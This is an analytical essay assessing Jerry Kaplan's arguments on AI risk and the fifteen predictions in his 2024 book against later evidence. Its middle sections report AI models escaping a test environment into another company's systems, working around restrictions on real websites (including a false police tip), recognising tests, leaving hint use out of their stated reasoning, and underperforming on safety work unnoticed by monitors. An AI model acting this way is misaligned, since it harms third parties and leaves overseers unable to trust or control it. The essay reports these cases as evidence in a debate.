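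He overstates the psychology, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Gardner's theory has little experimental support. The warning also doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. One reader commenting on the essay at Persuasion pointed out that a machine could have very uneven abilities and still be dangerous. A system far better than any human at breaking into computers would be a threat even if it were very bad at folding laundry.

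The other idea is that AI could improve itself without limit. Kaplan responds with the example of a web browser that takes ten seconds to fetch a page. A programmer might cut that to one second and then to a tenth, but can never make the page arrive before the user asks for it. Kaplan is right that every such process has a limit, but the browser gets a hundred times faster without reaching it. His argument is reassuring only if AI's limit is close to human ability, which he does not try to show. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 suggest that the limit is not close to human ability in at least that field.

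The evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). AI has thus begun to speed up its own development, but a doubling is far from a runaway process, so Kaplan's forecast that there won't be one is still open.

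Kaplan's case against the treaty itself is stronger. He argues that no test separates a superintelligent system from an ordinary one, and that inspectors can't tell from satellite pictures whether a data centre is training AI or streaming films. This is a real difficulty, though lawmakers often get around such problems with a rough proxy. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets extra requirements for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In the same argument, Kaplan calls it "a sure bet" that many data centres will find other uses, which contradicts his forecast of October 2025, when he pictured them rusting in deserts after a crash.

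Kaplan still wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the most powerful AI systems. Many of the people he calls "doomers" would welcome such oversight.

### Harm without a will

The most serious objection to Kaplan is that a machine can do terrible harm without wanting anything. The Persuasion reader who wrote about uneven abilities gave the example of a calculator wired to a gun and programmed to fire whenever the answer is 13, so that it shoots anyone who types 6 + 7. More capable machines are more dangerous because they can find more ways to reach a goal, including ways their designers never thought to forbid. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect" if powerful AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends.

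Kaplan (2015), in *The hidden dangers of our robotic rivals*, had given a real example of harm caused by machines with no will of their own. On 6 May 2010, automatic trading programs drove the American stock market down by nearly 10% in minutes, wiping out over $1 trillion in value. He wrote that the programs were "doing exactly what they were designed to do". A five-second halt in trading stopped the fall, and prices soon recovered.

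In 2026 Kaplan replied that such failures are bugs, for which people are responsible. He discussed a recent case in which an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and told the model to attempt advanced attacks. Kaplan noted that the model afterwards "finished its assigned task and dutifully reported its results" rather than running wild. He concluded that if somebody orders an AI to wipe out humanity, "that's on us".

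The case counts against the idea of a machine with secret ambitions, but it also fits the objection very well. OpenAI wanted to measure the model's skill, but the model tried to cheat on the test, and an outside company suffered a break-in that nobody had ordered. Kaplan and his critics could agree on what happened, even if he called it a bug and they called it a badly specified goal.

Anthropic described less dramatic cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact of the cases minimal but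 suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Kaplan seems to have learned the lesson about agents, models that act with software or on the internet as well as answering questions. In the introduction to her October 2026 interview with him, Lehmann summarises his view that a chatbot is like a dog that can bark but can't bite, and that agents are "another matter". A chatbot could have drafted the false tip, but a person would have had to send it. Kaplan still dismissed talk of machines rising up as "complete and absolute nonsense". The risks Lehmann lists from their conversation are practical ones, such as cybersecurity and product liability.

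### How hard is the design problem?

Kaplan and his critics agree on more than they tend to admit. In 2017 he wrote that HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills its crewmates to avoid being switched off only because "its designers failed to prioritize its goals properly". Researchers who fear superintelligence would say the same. They work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend, because they think nobody yet knows how to do it reliably.

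Kaplan thought it would be fairly easy to build AI that wouldn't kill people. In December 2016 he asked his audience "How hard is it" for an engineer to build in something to the effect that killing people is not a good idea. This would have been fairly easy in an expert system such as MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, because its builders could read every rule, find the faulty one and rewrite it. A large language model has no such list of rules. Developers shape its behaviour with examples and rewards, which adjust billions of numbers, and then test it to see what it has learned. They can train a model not to harm people, but they can't look up a rule to check that the training will hold in a situation they never tested.

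Kaplan's proposed standards in Communications of the ACM were sensible and ahead of their time. He wanted each autonomous system to carry a model of the setting it was built for, enter a "safe mode" when it strayed outside that setting, and pass certification exams before deployment, like crash tests for cars. Developers now test their models extensively before release. But crash tests work because a car can't behave differently when examiners are watching, and some language models can recognise a test. The incidents at Anthropic and Hugging Face also began during evaluations or internal use, so an exam required only before release would have come too late.

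In 2026 he added that AI has become easier to inspect, because users can click on a chatbot's "thinking…" indicator and read its deliberations. This helps, but the displayed reasoning can leave out factors that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged this in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

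In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 57% of the specialists who answered the question rated alignment as harder than other problems in AI, and 21% called it much harder. They could be too pessimistic, since the worst incidents so far have done little lasting damage. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also showed essentially no gap between safety work and other work, so not every language model has the fault found in Astra.

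Whether engineering standards can prevent serious misbehaviour is still an open question. The lack of an AI takeover so far does little to settle it, since most of the researchers surveyed in 2016 did not expect machines capable of a takeover for decades. How developers handle smaller faults is better evidence, and it is mixed. OpenAI traced the growth of Astra's underperformance to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, but its monitors had mostly missed the behaviour and its investigators did not find the exact cause.

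## The 2024 book on generative AI and its fifteen predictions

Long before those incidents, Kaplan had given up one of his main arguments, that AI was not becoming more general. In December 2016 he told the Carnegie Council that "we're not building ever more general technologies that are going to rival humans". ChatGPT came out six years later. In the introduction to his next book, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, 2024), he asks whether researchers have found artificial general intelligence and answers "a qualified yes".

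### What changed his mind

Kaplan was impressed that a single system could draft a college essay, write a sonnet and explain how to change a tyre. He told Publishers Weekly that this generality was "a major advance". In 2016 he thought it was a mistake to call machines creative, but he later described the new systems as "for lack of a better word, creative" in an interview for Huawei's *This is gonna change everything*.

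He also came to believe that these systems represent meaning. In his 2017 essay for Communications of the ACM, he had said that machine translation relied more on "statistical correlations" than on any fundamental advance in understanding language. In the book, he explains that a language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each an embedding, a long list of numbers that places it in relation to the others.

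If each list had only two numbers, one for royalty and one for maleness, "king" might be (0.9, 0.9), "man" (0.1, 0.9) and "woman" (0.1, 0.1). Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives (0.9, 0.1), which is about where "queen" would be. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, most with no obvious meaning, but the same arithmetic roughly works on them. Kaplan compares embeddings to a dictionary, which also defines words using other words.

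But embeddings are also statistical correlations, since a model learns them from which words appear near each other. Researchers had published the king-and-queen result in 2013, more than three years before Kaplan's essay. He was mostly reinterpreting a known method after seeing how much it could do at a larger scale.

His "yes" is qualified because he still denies that machines have minds or goals of their own. He repeats his line from 2017 that there is no "they", and he calls the fear of human extinction "vastly overblown". In Asia Economy's *AI New Year Interview: Jerry Kaplan* (December 2023), he said that building an AI able to destroy humanity would take an effort like the Manhattan Project, and even that might fail. This argument concerns people who set out to build such a machine, so it doesn't answer critics who worry about harmful side effects.

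In the same interview, Kaplan opposed a pause in AI research but praised a recent American executive order as "a good first step". The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, made developers report test results for systems above a threshold of computing power. Such a threshold could also serve as a rough test in the kind of superintelligence treaty Kaplan opposed in 2026.

### A gentler forecast about work

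Kaplan became much less worried about jobs. His 2015 book warned that the transition "may be protracted and brutal", according to its publisher. In *Jerry Kaplan on the new Renaissance, AI's impact on work, prompt engineering* (2024), an episode of the podcast Amplifying Cognition, he said that automation usually puts people out of work in the short run but that the problem "very quickly" resolves itself.

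Kaplan told Asia Economy that AI would take over some of the work of writers, lawyers, doctors and designers, and that the remaining workers would produce more. Their wages would rise, costs would fall, and the extra demand would create new markets. In 2015 he had argued that pay no longer followed productivity, and he did not explain to the newspaper why AI would change that.

In the chapter on jobs, he expects that people with more money to spend will turn hobbies such as growing orchids or knitting into careers. This is close to the society of artisans he imagined in 2017. He still held to the idea in October 2026, when he told Lehmann that AI will make human craft more valuable.

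Kaplan was harsher about his own field. Kirkus Reviews quotes him as writing in *Generative Artificial Intelligence* that "software engineering, as it's practiced today, is dead", because everyone will be able to program. The fall in young programmers' employment gives this some support, but companies still employ software engineers, and the words "as it's practiced today" make the forecast hard to prove wrong.

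In the 2024 introduction, Kaplan gives less attention to the distribution of wealth, which was half the subject of his 2015 book. He concedes that AI's benefits may go mainly to the rich, but a few pages later he predicts that AI may reduce income inequality.

### The fifteen predictions

At the end of the introduction, Kaplan lists fifteen predictions and invites readers to work out his "batting average". None has a date more exact than "shortly" or "quite soon".

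| Prediction | Verdict | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules and tools will limit the worst harms | Borne out | Under a US law of May 2025, the Take It Down Act, platforms must remove sexual images posted without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request |
| 2. Systems will learn continuously and remember users | Partly borne out | Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations, but the underlying model does not learn from each one as it happens |
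| 3. Systems will learn directly from cameras and microphones | Partly borne out | Meta's V-JEPA 2 (June 2025) learned to control a robot arm with the help of 62 hours of robot video, but language models still learn mainly from material that people made |
| 4. Developers will adequately control hallucination | Partly borne out | Some newer models guess less, but a fifth of AI assistants' answers about the news had major errors in a 2025 study |
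| 5. Systems will inspect their own workings and may help improve their designs | Still open | In a 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed a concept planted in its processing about 20% of the time |
| 6. A market will grow up in specialised systems and data | Borne out | Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data |
| 7. Free or cheap open models will perform comparably well | Partly borne out | The best open-weight model was about three months behind in December 2026, but several leading companies keep their best models closed |
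| 8. An industry will test AI systems | Borne out | METR, an independent evaluator, assessed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 |
| 9. Personal assistants will screen calls, book trips and negotiate for users | Partly borne out | iPhones can screen calls and ChatGPT can make bookings with the user's approval (both since 2025), but negotiation is not yet an everyday use |
| 10. Electronic lawyers will plead before electronic arbitrators | Still open | The American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for some construction disputes, with a human reviewing its decisions |
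| 11. Cheap medical care beyond human practitioners will improve health in poor countries | Still open | AI advice reduced clinicians' errors in a 2025 study in Nairobi, but the clinicians still treated the patients |
| 12. Some people will turn to chatbots for companionship | Borne out | In a 2025 survey, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion |
| 13. AI will narrow the gap between experts and amateurs, and perhaps reduce income inequality | Partly borne out | Weaker workers gained most in several experiments, but income inequality shows no clear effect |
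| 14. Machines will write for other machines to read | Partly borne out | AI now writes and summarises a great deal of text, but people still read the summaries |
| 15. Some failings will prove to be built into the design | Too vague to score | Kaplan names no task and no date |

Four of the fifteen predictions came true, and seven partly did. If each of those seven counts as half a point, Kaplan scores 7.5 out of 15, or .500, an average he describes in the book as exceptional for a baseball player.

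But all four clear successes were safe predictions when he made them. He admits the one about regulation was "a gimme", and European Union negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. OpenAI opened a shop for specialised chatbots in January 2024, a month before the book came out, and said users had already made three million of them. The group that became METR had tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. People had been confiding in the companion chatbot Replika since 2017. Without these four, he scores 3.5 out of 11, or about .320.

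Kaplan's prediction about companionship is also hard to get wrong, since he claims only that "some people" will turn to chatbots. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025 and found that about half used AI companions regularly, though Kaplan had mainly expected elderly and isolated people to use them. He didn't hold this view consistently. Weeks before the book appeared, he said on Amplifying Cognition that nobody would tell their troubles to an electronic bartender, and that making people feel less alone was a job "we would never want to delegate to a machine".

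Kaplan was much bolder about medicine, predicting a dramatic fall in infant mortality and care that does not depend on human practitioners. A study by OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health (Korom et al., 2025) compared nearly 40,000 patient visits with and without an AI tool that warned clinicians of possible mistakes. The tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, which is useful but falls short of what Kaplan predicted.

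The prediction about machines writing for one another is coming true mainly on the web. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. When people don't click through from a summary, often only a machine processes the original web page, though a person still reads the summary.

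### Hallucination

Kaplan named three remedies for hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up: better training data, references to sources, and a measure of confidence in each answer. His timing was optimistic, but the remedies were sensible.

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why confidence matters. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses with a one in ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while one that says "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. If wrong answers lost half a point, the same guess would score 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or −0.35, on average, and saying "I don't know" would score higher.

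OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on hard factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. By declining more often, the newer model made about two-thirds fewer errors, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

References have helped less than Kaplan hoped. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) put about 200 legal questions to commercial research tools that look up documents before they answer. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, sometimes by citing a real case that did not support the claim. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025) had journalists in 18 countries check about 3,000 answers that four popular assistants gave to questions about the news. The journalists found serious problems with sources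 in 31% of the answers and major problems with accuracy in 20%.

Those systems are now old, and current models probably do better. Kaplan also never defined "adequately", and an error rate that is acceptable in a holiday plan would be dangerous in a prescription. In 2023 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the computer scientist Michael Osborne had made nearly the opposite forecast. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets*, they expected that hallucination would remain a problem and that firms would mostly keep a human in the loop. Their forecast was more accurate than Kaplan's, at least through 2025.

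### Systems that inspect themselves

Kaplan compared a model's inspection of its own workings to imaging a brain while it thinks. The most direct test of this ability is *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), from Anthropic. Lindsey first recorded the pattern of internal activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. He could check the model's answer because he knew which concept he had added.

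At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when none had been planted. A model that was guessing would rarely have named the right concept. But that success rate is too low for anyone to rely on this ability to find a fault.

Models can also be wrong about how they work. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, another Anthropic study from 2025, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

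Kaplan thought AI might help improve its own designs by inspecting itself. AI already helps with AI research, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, but largely by writing code and running experiments, which don't require self-inspection.

### Open models

Kaplan predicted that open models would ease the worry about a few big technology companies controlling AI. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code. Its timeline shows that Meta and the French company Mistral had released four important open-weight models in 2023, so Kaplan could be confident that more would come, but predicting that they would perform "comparably well" was riskier.

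A common way to measure the gap between open and closed models is to take an open model's test score and look up how long ago a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used this method to put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

By coincidence, that was the day the gap was supposed to close. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, had extended the trend on a leading index of AI ability and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin rightly doubted the result, because the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period.

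Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on tests of how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If an open model can do a job that takes a person four hours, the best closed model can do one that takes about seven.

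That is close enough for a lot of paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that the newest open models could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. They thought this was new, and that hardly anyone had done economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025. Lower prices also help open models compete. According to Mozilla, the best one cost 60% as much as the leading closed model in September.

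Kaplan's explanation has held up less well. He expected the big companies to give their systems away and benefit from the unpaid work of outside engineers, as happened with the Linux operating system. Alibaba and Meta have released important open models, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best ones. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Engineers outside the company can adapt such a model, but they can't rebuild it from its source as they can with Linux.

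On Amplifying Cognition, Kaplan added a forecast with a rare time limit. Within three to five years, he said, AI would need far less computing power, and there would be no need to keep building bigger systems. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* supports him on efficiency, since it found that the price of using a model as good as the original ChatGPT fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens in about two years. But companies have used the savings to build larger models and serve more customers, as Anthropic's spending commitments suggest. The five years end in January 2029, so his forecast about size could still prove right.

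### Experts and beginners

The evidence that AI helps weaker workers most was already available when Kaplan wrote. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond), first circulated in 2023 and published in 2025, followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. The company gave some agents an AI tool for suggesting replies before it gave the tool to others, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. The least experienced agents gained most, while the best agents worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

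Suppose a beginner solves two problems an hour and an expert solves three, so the expert leads by 50%. If AI makes the beginner 30% faster and does nothing for the expert, the beginner solves 2.6 an hour and the expert's lead shrinks to about 15%.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) found a similar pattern among 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, the quality of work rose by 43% among consultants who had started below average and by 17% among those who had started above it. But on a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

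In more open-ended work, AI can instead widen the gap between strong and weak performers. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave a random half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Among those given the adviser, owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while the results of those who had been doing badly fell by about 8%. A support agent receives a suggested reply to a specific question, but a business owner has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. People who are already good at business may be better at both.

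It is less clear whether narrower skill gaps will reduce inequality. In February 2024, the same month as Kaplan's book, the economist David Autor argued that fears of mass unemployment were misplaced, because rich countries would run out of workers before they ran out of jobs. Autor (2024) also argued that AI could let more people do work now reserved for highly trained experts. But if beginners can do experts' work, experts' pay may fall without beginners' pay rising much. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) lists among the concerns about AI that skills people paid a lot to acquire could lose value.

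The experiments also cover only people who have jobs. American payroll records suggest that employers are hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, so AI may narrow the gap between beginners and experts at work while leaving some beginners without jobs. Kaplan was right that AI would narrow the skill gap in many routine tasks, but so far there is little sign of the fall in inequality he thought might follow.

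### Limits built into the design

Kaplan's last prediction is that generative AI will "consistently fall short" on some kinds of tasks because of its basic design. He limits the prediction to the present technical approach, so if a later system succeeds, he can say the approach has changed. Earlier in the introduction, he notes that an upgrade tends to appear as soon as someone points out a limitation.

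*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, is a well-known attempt to find such a limit. It tested reasoning models on progressively harder versions of the same puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. The models solved small stacks, but their accuracy fell to zero on stacks beyond a certain size.

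Critics objected that the models had to write out every move and could run out of space. Alex Lawsen, a researcher who replied to the paper, instead asked models for a short program to print the moves, and found they could write one for fifteen disks. The models may therefore have failed more because of the test's format than because they could not solve the puzzle. AI's proofs of famous conjectures in 2026 also make it harder to argue that language models cannot sustain long chains of reasoning.

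Kaplan came closest to naming a limit when he discussed, on Amplifying Cognition, the tricks people use to get chatbots to break their rules. He said that developers can patch any hole but users will always be able to find another. He called some of these problems "fundamental limitations to the technology", but a moment later said he expected them to come under control.
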